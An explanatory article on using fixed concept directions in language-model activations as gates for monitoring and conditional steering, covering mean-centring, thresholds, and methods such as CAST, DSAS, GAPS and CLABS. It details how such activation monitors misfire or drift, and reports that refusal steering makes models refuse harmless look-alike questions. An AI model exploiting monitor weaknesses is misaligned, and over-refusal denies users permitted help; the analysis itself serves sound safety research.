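# Can one fixed direction in a language model's activations reliably mark a behavioural concept?

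## How a concept direction is found and used as a gate

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal states that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour, such as toxicity or the refusal of a request. To check for the concept, developers measure how closely the model's internal state at some point in a text aligns with the vector, and treat close alignment as a sign that the concept is present. This check takes little computation, and developers use it to monitor a model's output, decide when to intervene, and sort training data. They usually compute the vector once, from one set of examples, and then reuse it unchanged on text, and sometimes on model versions, that those examples did not cover.

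A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The token's vector at each layer is called its activation. In one common size of Llama, Meta's family of open models, *d* is 4,096.

Most concept directions come from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give it in a form that simplifies to

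$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer *k*'s attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. Because of attention, the same word has different activations in different conversations. Activations also grow longer with depth because every layer adds to the sum, and *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives this as a reason for measuring angles between activations instead of distances.

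### Computing the direction and the gate

The usual starting point is a set of contrast pairs: two texts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the concept is present. A truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question would do. The researcher runs the model on both sides of every pair, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average of one side from the average of the other. The result is the difference-in-means direction:

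$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_i h_i^{-}, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The second step scales the vector to length one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes activation differences as the most widely used family of methods for finding a direction and lists three others: the weights of a trained classifier, the main axes of variation in the data, and vectors tuned by gradient descent. The paper's method scales each pair's difference to unit length before summing, so a few pairs with very large differences cannot dominate the total.

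Contrast pairs rarely isolate one concept. Nguyen and Leng give the example of "king" and "queen", which could represent a change of gender, a step from k-words to q-words, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many pairs removes differences peculiar to individual pairs, but it keeps any difference the pairs share. If every toxic example in a dataset is also short and informal, the "toxicity" direction will contain some shortness and informality.

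With *u* in hand, two numbers describe how an activation *h* relates to it:

$$\text{projection} = u\cdot h, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The projection is the signed length of the part of *h* that lies along *u*. The cosine is the projection divided by the length of *h*, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A cosine gate fires when the cosine exceeds τ, a threshold chosen on example data. When the gate fires, it may raise an alarm, drop a training example or, in conditional steering, add a vector that changes what the model does next.

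A linear probe similarly computes a score $w\cdot h + b$ and compares it with a cut-off, but its *w* comes from training. The training procedure fits *w* and *b* to separate labelled examples as well as possible, and the fitted *w* will point away from other directions that would disturb the score. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish each concept's representation vector, which is added to the activation when the concept is present, from its probe vector, which is used to read the concept back out.

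They illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", and made-up numbers show how it works. In two dimensions, let cat have the representation vector (1, 0) and happy have (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto cat's own vector gives 1 for a text about a cat, but also 0.6 for a cheerful text with no cat in it. The probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 and 0, which is what one wants. Its cosine with cat's representation vector is only 0.8. So two vectors can disagree noticeably in angle while both are correct answers, to different questions. (How far the methods diverge on real concepts is a matter for the truthfulness and sentiment studies.)

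Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the same distinction by changing coordinates. If we rewrite every activation *h* as $Ah + t$, where *A* is any invertible matrix and *t* is a fixed vector, a difference of means *v* becomes $Av$, but a probe *w* must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings. Equating the two requires an extra assumption about which lengths and angles are meaningful. A successful steering experiment, where adding *v* changes the model's behaviour, is therefore weak evidence that a cosine with *v* detects the behaviour.

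### Linear representation and superposition

All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. As Barez and colleagues state it, adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly, and projecting the activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The weak form of the hypothesis applies to some concepts and the strong form to all, so that under the strong form any activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions.

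The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, which models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak form has a lot of support, but much depends on how one defines the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on this model told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that told "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept definition and dataset.

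Even concepts that have directions must share the available space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on synthetic data use such directions to represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. Because the directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like the slight presence of many others. This interference is tolerable when few features are active at once.

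Superposition would also explain polysemanticity, the tendency of one unit or direction to respond to several unrelated things. This explanation is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

The effect on a gate is easy to write down. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, if feature *j* is present with strength $z_j$ and has representation vector $a_j$, then the probe vector $b_i$ for feature *i* returns

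$$\hat z_i = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

Every term with *j* ≠ *i* is contamination, and where $b_i\cdot a_j$ is positive, the presence of *j* inflates the reading for *i*. They also prove that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice for linear reading with little contamination, and that the requirement cannot fall far below that. The number of features can therefore be enormous, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions required. These are worst-case guarantees, but they suggest that a direction that gives clean readings on short single-topic examples could be noisier on text where many concepts are active at once.

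Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap slightly by chance. Their cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors from real models vary more. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what neighbouring layers of Llama add to the residual stream on different, unrelated tokens, and finds a standard deviation of 0.033. This is about twice the value for random directions because the additions cluster in some 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

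### The common offset

Chance overlaps average out to about zero, but overlaps between whole activations often do not. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in UniAR, a model that handles both text and images, two random text activations in the middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75. Even a text activation and an image activation average 0.65. This is called anisotropy, meaning that the activations sit in a narrow cone, displaced from the origin in a shared direction.

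*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to measure the displacement. One is the average cosine between random pairs of activations. The other is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations, a ratio that is near 0 when the activations point in all directions and near 1 when one shared direction dominates. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, reports a ratio of 0.95 for its 169 groups.

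To see what this does to a gate, split an activation into parts, as Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, do:

$$h = \alpha f + b + \varepsilon$$

where *f* is the concept's direction, α its strength in this token, *b* an offset common to all activations, and ε everything else. When one computes a difference in means, *b* appears in both averages and cancels. When one then takes the cosine of *u* with a fresh activation, *b* is still there. Every token's score therefore contains the same extra term $u\cdot b$, concept or no concept, unless *u* happens to be perpendicular to the offset.

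Mean-centring removes the term by subtracting the average activation μ, computed over a broad sample of text, before taking the cosine:

$$\text{centred cosine} = \frac{u\cdot(h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

Centring can greatly reduce cosine similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped activations from a small model, Pythia-160m, into clusters and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) applies centring before computing any of its metrics, partly because a few dimensions can dominate similarity scores while contributing little to what the model does.

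Jorgensen and colleagues popularised the technique in 2023, but for making steering vectors rather than gates. They had examples of a target behaviour but no opposites to contrast them with, so they subtracted the average activation over general training text from the average over the target examples. They then looked up which words each vector most resembled in GPT-2 XL. Without the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories had the same top five words, led by "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction gave "interstellar".

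They also tested vectors meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in the model GPT-J. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from two tasks. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset did not seem to predict whether it would. The offset was far smaller in the Llama-2 models than in GPT-J. These experiments did not measure detection, so they only give a reason to try centring in a gate.

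*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) finds that activations group by prompt type, task and language, so it subtracts a separate mean for each group. A gate that subtracts one global mean would still leave an offset in every group. Centring does not always help. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, it raised the correlation between the model's representation of demographic groups and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 when all groups were analysed together, but lowered it within each of the three types of group where the study tried it.

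### A worked threshold

Suppose a gate has a threshold of 0.08 and meets three tokens.

| Token | Length of activation | Component along *u* | Cosine | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | fires |
| Concept present, longer activation | 150 | 10 | 0.067 | misses it |
| Neutral, with 9 from the offset | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | fires wrongly |

The concept is equally present in the first and second rows, but the second activation is larger because it also contains something else, and this lowers the cosine below the threshold. In the third row the concept is absent, and the cosine comes entirely from the common offset.

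A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If the offset adds 9 to every token, a concept token of length 150 with a concept component of 10 scores 19/150, or 0.127. A neutral token of length 70 scores 9/70, or 0.129, so no threshold can accept the concept token and reject the neutral one. Subtracting the mean reduces the neutral token's score to zero. An average cosine of 0.75 between random activations implies that the offset accounts for about three quarters of their squared length, so subtracting it would roughly halve a typical length and double the cosine that a given concept component produces. A threshold chosen on raw activations therefore has to be chosen again after centring.

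Centring does not fix the missed token in the second row. One could gate on the projection without dividing by length, but the threshold would then depend on the overall scale of the activations, which differs from layer to layer.

Whether a cosine of 0.08 counts as significant depends heavily on the baseline. It is five times the 0.016 typical of random directions, so it would almost never occur by chance. But it is only about two and a half times the spread of 0.033 measured between Llama's layer outputs. If the scores of neutral tokens followed a bell curve with that spread, several in every thousand would exceed 0.08. This figure doesn't predict how often a real gate would fire on neutral tokens, because the spread was not measured by comparing whole activations with a concept direction.

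### Measuring whether the gate is right

Four standard measures describe how well a gate performs on labelled examples. Recall is the share of true cases on which the gate fires, and the false-positive rate is the same share for neutral cases. Precision is the share of firings that are correct. These three measures depend on the threshold, but the fourth, AUC, does not. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUC well below 0.5 means the direction ranks examples backwards.

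When a concept is rare, a gate can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept, and a gate has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It fires on 90 tokens that carry the concept and 495 that don't, so its precision is about 15%.

A gate can also start to fail while its AUC stays the same. Suppose an update to the model lowers every cosine by 0.03. The ranking of examples doesn't change, so neither does the AUC, but a token that scored 0.10 now scores 0.07, and a gate set at 0.08 misses it. A high AUC for a newly trained probe shows that the concept can still be read from the activations, and a high AUC for the old direction shows that it can still be read with that direction. Checking whether the gate still makes the right decisions requires measuring precision and recall at the old threshold.

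### Tokens, prompts and model versions

Reusing a fixed direction involves assumptions about tokens, prompts and model versions, and evidence for one says little about the others.

The assumption about tokens is that, within text like the original examples, the cosine is high where the concept occurs and low elsewhere. This may not hold, because researchers often compute a direction from the last token of each prompt, or from an average over tokens, and then apply it to every token separately. Good precision and recall against token-by-token labels would support the assumption. Frequent high cosines on punctuation or unrelated words would count against it, as would a random direction that did almost as well on the same test.

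Using the gate on new prompts assumes that the direction still tracks the concept when the topic, format or language changes, or when a conversation gets longer. Researchers can test this directly by evaluating the old direction on labelled text of the new kind. If the AUC stays high and only the threshold fails, a likely cause is a shift in the offset, and a new mean may repair the gate. If the AUC drops to 0.5 or below, recalibrating the threshold will not help. They also recompute the direction in the new context and report its rotation, the angle between old and new. A large rotation is a warning, but it does not prove that the old direction has failed. As the cat and happy example shows, vectors with a cosine of 0.8 may both track the concept, and how much the angle harms performance depends on what else varies in the text.

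A concept direction may not carry over from one model version to another. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply an invertible transformation to a set of word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates entirely but leaves the model's behaviour identical. There is thus no particular reason for two separately trained models to represent a concept in the same direction. A fine-tuned or compressed copy is more likely to keep the direction because it starts from the original's weights, but how far it drifts has to be measured. One can test this by comparing a frozen probe, trained on the old version and applied unchanged to the new one, with a probe retrained on the new version. If the frozen probe works as well as the retrained one, the direction has survived. If only the retrained probe works, the concept is still readable but its direction has moved.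 If neither works, that layer no longer holds the concept in a form that a linear probe can find.

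## Gates that decide when to steer

Adding a steering vector at every token also disturbs activations that needed no correction, which makes the text less fluent. A cosine gate could limit this damage by adding the vector only where the behaviour occurs, provided that it identifies those tokens correctly.

Early support for the idea came from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, in which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and "myopia", a preference for immediate reward. They took activations at the final answer letter of paired multiple-choice questions that differed only in that letter. They then coloured each token in two ordinary responses from Llama 2 7B Chat by the cosine similarity between its layer 13 activation and one of the directions.

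In the first response, the model turned down a request for help hacking a friend's Instagram account. "I cannot help" and "I strongly advise against" scored positive on the refusal vector, while the words describing the hack scored negative. In the second, the model had to choose between a small cake now and a larger one later, and the words "just a small one now" scored positive on the myopia vector. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the vectors can detect a behaviour at the tokens where one would expect it.

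The vector was taken from single answer letters, so it is encouraging that it produces a sensible pattern on running prose. In the cake example, however, the model chose the larger cake, and "just a small one now" comes from the clause in which it rejects the alternative. A gate set to fire on positive scores would have fired in a response that made no myopic choice. The vector may respond to any mention of immediate reward, whether or not the model chooses it.

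Two chosen examples also cannot establish an error rate. Almost any direction, even a random one, gives some tokens positive scores and others negative ones, and readers who look for a pattern in the colours will often find one. Measuring precision and recall would require randomly chosen responses, labelled by people who had not seen the scores. The behaviour should be absent from many of these responses, because a gate in use would mostly process responses without it.

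### CAST: one decision per prompt

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built CAST, a method that uses similarity scores to control when to steer a model. Adding the behaviour vector makes the model refuse, and the condition vector *c* determines whether to add it.

To get a condition vector for harmful requests, they generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in total, and matched each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component, the axis along which the centred activations vary most. This axis lies close to the difference between the harmful and harmless means if harmfulness is the main source of variation in the data.

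When a new prompt arrives, CAST compares its activation *h* with the projection of *h* onto *c*, and fires if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ:

$$\text{sim}\left(h,\ \frac{c\cdot h}{c\cdot c}\,c\right) = \frac{|c\cdot h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert} > \theta$$

Writing out the cosine gives the middle expression, which is the *absolute value* of the cosine between *h* and *c*. An activation that points along *c* therefore gets the same score as one that points equally far in the opposite direction. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection before comparing, which squashes large coordinates but preserves this symmetry.

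The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every token the model then generates. Its results are therefore evidence about classifying whole prompts, not individual tokens.

Finally, Lee and colleagues test combinations of layer, threshold θ and comparison direction (whether the gate fires above or below θ) on the training prompts. They keep the combination with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3, this was layer 7, with the gate firing when the similarity was *below* 0.048.

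In this model, harmful prompts were less similar to the harmfulness vector than harmless prompts. A likely reason is that the method subtracts the mean when it computes *c* but not when it checks a new prompt, so the common offset contributes to every score. If the offset points one way along *c* and harmful content moves activations the other way, harmful content brings the score closer to zero. Whatever the cause, high similarity does not indicate harmfulness in this model. The gate is a one-dimensional classifier, and the labelled examples determine which side of the threshold counts as harmful.

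The gate classified prompts well. Lee and colleagues tested it on 500 new Alpaca instructions and 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
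| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

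These figures combine the gate's errors with the behaviour vector's, but one can roughly separate them. Suppose the gate fires on a share *r* of harmful prompts, and the prompts it misses are no different from the rest. For Hermes 2 Pro, the refusal rate under CAST should then be 98.0*r* + 19.3(1 − *r*). Setting this equal to the observed 83.3 gives a recall of about 81%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. For Zephyr, the estimates are 83% and 7%. The method fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, where steering barely changes the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the estimated recall exceeds 100%.

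The harmful and harmless prompts in this test come from different datasets, which differ in tone and format as well as in harm, so the condition vector may partly detect which dataset a prompt resembles. A second experiment controls better for these differences. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts into five categories, such as hate speech and legal opinions, while keeping the first word, approximate length and sentence structure. Selective refusal still worked. When they restricted a model to one category and made it refuse everything else, the restriction worked better the further that category was in meaning from the others. It was more effective for hate speech than for legal opinions.

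The developers call the method "highly sensitive" to its settings. Useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0.0 and 0.1 for various conditions, whereas the harmfulness condition for Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. They found no range that suits all models and advise users to check the similarity scores a model produces before choosing a range to search. A threshold copied from Hermes to Zephyr would probably sit far below nearly all of Zephyr's scores, so the gate would fire almost always or almost never, depending on whether it is set to fire above or below the threshold.

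### CAST as a baseline

By 2026 CAST had become a standard baseline. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, used it to reduce toxic text from two small models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They took 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings, sampled ten continuations of each, and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. Strong enough steering can suppress any behaviour but make the model useless, so they held every method to the same limits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, could fall by at most 3%.

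Within those limits, CAST reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.70% on Gemma-3 and from 6.42% to 3.56% on Qwen-3. This reduction is useful, but more than half of the toxic continuations remained. Unlike in CAST's original test, the gate made a new decision at every generated token.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of error that CAST's original test could easily miss. For each harmful request that a given model had answered, it generates 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten benign neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the request's structure but have a harmless purpose, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. A good gate should fire on the variants but not on the neighbours.

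They ran CAST and three other steering methods on four models. They found that steering can strongly suppress the harmful variants and leave MMLU scores nearly unchanged, but the model also starts refusing many of the benign neighbours. A false-positive rate measured on everyday Alpaca instructions is therefore a poor guide to the rate on harmless questions like a chemistry student's about a toxic gas. The harmless examples need to include the cases most likely to be mistaken for the concept.

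### DSAS: a probe for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a strength between 0 and 1 for each token. If *T*(*h*) is the activation after a full push, their method, DSAS, produces a blend:

$$h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h + b)}}$$

The gate *g* is a linear probe with its score converted to a probability. The developers train one for each layer they steer, using undesired inputs, such as toxic sentences, and control inputs that the method should leave alone. Before fitting, they subtract the mean and keep only the main axes of variation so that the probe is less likely to fit noise. Unlike CAST's score, the probe's score has a sign, and its bias term *b* absorbs the common offset, at least on text similar to the training data.

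Nobody had labelled which tokens in a toxic sentence are toxic, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the probe on activations averaged over each sentence, then apply it to single tokens. They acknowledge that averaging is not optimal but consider it more stable than giving every token its sentence's label.

A sentence's average score is much less noisy than the scores of its individual tokens, so a boundary that works well for sentences may work poorly for tokens. In a made-up example, a toxic sentence has 20 tokens, two of which score 10 while the rest score 0, so its average is 1. A neutral sentence averages 0, and a sensible boundary is 0.5. If every token's score also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 2, the sentence average has a standard deviation of only about 0.45. About 13% of neutral sentences then cross the boundary, compared with about 40%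 of neutral tokens. The figures would be different in a real model, where attention spreads information between tokens, but high accuracy on sentences would still not guarantee high accuracy on tokens.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gate's probabilities are well calibrated and that DSAS reduces toxicity more than CAST while preserving the model's abilities. In the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, neither method has a clear lead. Toxicity with DSAS was 3.52% on Gemma-3 and 4.06% on Qwen-3, compared with 3.70% and 3.56% with CAST. Each figure comes from 5,000 continuations, so the differences amount to only 9 and 25 continuations. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also train the probe on unsteered activations but apply it to activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed. They argue that this is harmless because an activation that is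 already corrected gets a lower score and is steered less.

### GAPS: a test for every dimension

CAST and DSAS both decide how much of the vector to add, and then add it to all dimensions of the activation. GAPS keeps their decision *g*(*h*) and multiplies it by two tests for each dimension:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\left(m^{\text{sep}}\odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\right)\odot v$$

Here *v* is the steering vector, α is its strength, and ⊙ means multiplying dimension by dimension. Both *m* terms are vectors of zeros and ones. The first, $m^{\text{sep}}$, is fixed in advance and keeps only dimensions whose values differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples. The second, $m^{\text{post}}$, depends on the current token. For each dimension, the researchers fit one bell curve to the toxic examples and another to the non-toxic examples, and $m^{\text{post}}$ keeps the dimension if its current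 value is more likely under the toxic curve.

Combined with DSAS, the two tests reduced toxic continuations on Gemma-3 to 24 out of 5,000 (0.48%), compared with 176 (3.52%) for DSAS alone and 326 (6.52%) without steering. The other three combinations of model and gate had toxicity rates between 2.12% and 2.32%. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cut-off for $m^{\text{sep}}$ on the same setting that gave 0.48%, but this matters little because every cut-off they tried there gave between 0.40% and 0.70%.

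The individual tests are very weak detectors of toxicity. The first test keeps a dimension if its AUC is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. With the 5,000 examples per class used for toxicity, the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 0.006, so an AUC of about 0.54 is enough to pass. At that cut-off, two equally wide bell curves would have centres only a seventh of a standard deviation apart, and the second test would classify a value correctly about 53% of the time. The stronger dimensions do better, but the gain may come as much from sparing dimensions that didn't need a push as from locating toxicity more precisely. Sparing them leaves room within the allowance for a stronger push on the others.

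They also tried a "range" test, which shows why a gate has to be based on ordinary text as well as the concept. It triggers steering whenever a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the *toxic* average, without using the non-toxic examples. If the two curves overlap as heavily as in the example above, about 99% of non-toxic values would pass it. Comparing both curves worked better than the range test in all eight settings, which covered toxicity and the removal of topics such as football.

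### CFP and CLABS: steering on a budget

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) gives every gate the same budget *p*, the fraction of generated tokens it may steer. Without a shared budget, it would be hard to tell whether one gate did better because it steered better tokens or simply more of them. All gates also add the same vector at the same strength, so they differ only in which tokens they steer.

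The vector *v* comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The researchers find the ten features that are most elevated on text with the behaviour, add up their directions and scale the sum to length one. Their simpler gate, CFP, then takes a plain projection:

$$\text{steer token } t \ \text{ if } \ u\cdot h_t \le \tau, \qquad u = \text{sign}(\alpha)\,v$$

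The sign of the strength α orients *u* towards the desired behaviour, so CFP steers the tokens least aligned with that behaviour. When the task is to suppress toxicity, CFP resembles a toxicity detector because it selects the tokens that project most strongly onto the toxicity direction. When the task is to induce fear, it selects the tokens with the least fear in them.

The second gate, CLABS, adds a short memory. It converts the projection to a standardised score $\hat s_t$ by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation on calibration text. It then measures the shortfall from a target $s^*$, keeps a running average of the shortfall, and turns both into a probability of steering:

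$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = \text{clip}(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t;\,0,1)$$

The clip keeps $p_t$ between 0 and 1. Eshraghi and colleagues set $\kappa_p$ to 1.0 and both $\kappa_i$ and β to 0.2. If there was no earlier shortfall, a single token that falls one standard deviation short raises the probability by 1.0 through the current-token term and by only 0.04 through the memory. If the shortfall persists, the memory's contribution grows to 0.2. A sustained drift therefore leads to more steering than a brief dip, although the current token has the larger effect.

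They tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness. When the fewest tokens were steered, both gates shifted behaviour two to three times as much as steering the same number of random tokens. The advantage shrank as more tokens were steered, because gated and random selection overlap almost completely when nearly every token is chosen. The gates also preserved fluency better. When half the tokens were steered to reduce toxicity in Gemma, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 30.2 with random selection, but only to 24.5 with CFP and 23.9 with CLABS. Steering every token raised it to 41.2.

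A further experiment on Gemma tested the parts of CLABS separately at a budget of one half. Blind steering cut the toxicity score by 0.12, the current-token term alone by 0.21, and the full controller by 0.24. The projection of the current token therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over blind steering and the memory for a quarter, though the gain from the memory is not much larger than the variation between runs.

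The comparison with random choice is the right control, and it shows that the projection contains useful information about where to steer, but it doesn't show that the selected tokens carry the concept. The researchers set the threshold τ so that the gate steers the desired fraction of calibration tokens, without using token labels. With a target of 20%, the gate will steer about a fifth of the tokens in calibration text whether half of them are toxic or none are. If only 1% of tokens carry the concept and the gate steers 20%, at most one steered token in twenty can carry it, even with a perfect direction.

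Eshraghi and colleagues check that the gates trigger steering at the intended rate on new prompts, and the actual rates stay within 0.04 of the target. This shows that the scores have a stable distribution on text of the same kind, which is useful for a deployed gate but doesn't show that the gate is accurate. Calibration also has to run with steering on, because each steering step changes later scores. The resulting threshold is therefore specific to a particular combination of direction, strength and type of text.

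Part of the gates' advantage over random choice might come from a safeguard that keeps the projection onto *v* between 0 and 40 after each push. For toxicity on Gemma, the push is −35. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token with a projection of 30 would end at 0 instead of −5, a change of 30, while a token at 5 would also end at 0, a change of only 5. Choosing tokens with high projections would therefore produce a larger change per token, whether or not those tokens were toxic. The safeguard probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the gates also beat random choice on Llama, where the pushes were between 2.5 and 4 units and would reach the limits less often. A comparison that matched both the number of tokens and the total change in projection would show whether the safeguard contributes.

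### Cosine, projection and changing scores

CAST sets its threshold on a cosine and CFP on a projection, and neither kind of threshold carries over between models. Hermes 2 Pro and Zephyr both have activations of width 4,096, so two random directions would have the same typical cosine in each, yet their useful CAST thresholds differ by a factor of four or more. Projections also depend on the scale of the activations. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strongest push that preserved each model's fluency. For toxicity at the 16th layer, this was 35 units on Gemma and 4 on Llama, so a projection of 5 could be a minor fluctuation on Gemma but a large departure on Llama.

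Within a single model, whether the projection or the cosine is the better measure depends on why activations vary in length. If some tokens have activations twice as long in every component, the projection doubles while the cosine stays the same, so the cosine is safer. If the extra length comes from unrelated content, the cosine falls, as in the earlier worked threshold, and the projection is safer. Unrelated content seems the more likely cause in long texts that combine many topics, but confirming this requires comparing both measures on labelled tokens from the text itself.

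CLABS's standardised score is a reasonable compromise for moving between models. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, and both steps need only unlabelled text from the new model. But a high standardised score doesn't establish that the concept is present. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of tokens will score above a threshold of two standard deviations over the mean, even in text where the concept never appears.

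Longer responses cause a separate problem if a monitor flags a whole response whenever any token's score crosses the threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1% per token, it will wrongly flag 63% of harmless 100-token responses and practically all 1,000-token ones if errors are independent. To hold false alarms at 1% of harmless 1,000-token responses, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Real errors cluster, so the actual figures would be somewhat less extreme, but a threshold tuned on short examples will still raise more false alarms on long ones.

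Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a few high-scoring tokens count for less in a longer input. If ten tokens raise their scores by 0.5 each, the average rises by 0.1 for a 50-token input but by only 0.001 for a 5,000-token input. CAST computes its condition vectors from such averages, and Lee and colleagues note that averaging over longer prompts can introduce length-related biases. They suggest using the last token's activation instead. This avoids the dilution but relies on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that token.

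### When the concept is rare

A gate's precision falls as the concept becomes rarer. Suppose 1 token in 1,000 carries the concept, and the gate has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 tokens, it fires correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times, so its precision is about 9%.

This direction is good by the usual standards. If the scores of concept tokens and other tokens follow two bell curves of equal width, a recall of 95% at a 1% false-positive rate implies an AUC above 0.99. Raising the threshold would make a larger share of the firings correct, but it would also lower recall. For half of the firings to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, and recall on the same two curves would drop to 79%.

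The same arithmetic applies to prompts. As estimated above, CAST on Hermes 2 Pro had a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in a test where nearly half of the prompts were harmful. At these rates, if only 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 5% of the gate's firings would be correct. CAST sets its threshold by maximising F1 on a balanced training set, which suits balanced traffic. A developer who expects few harmful prompts should choose a stricter threshold.

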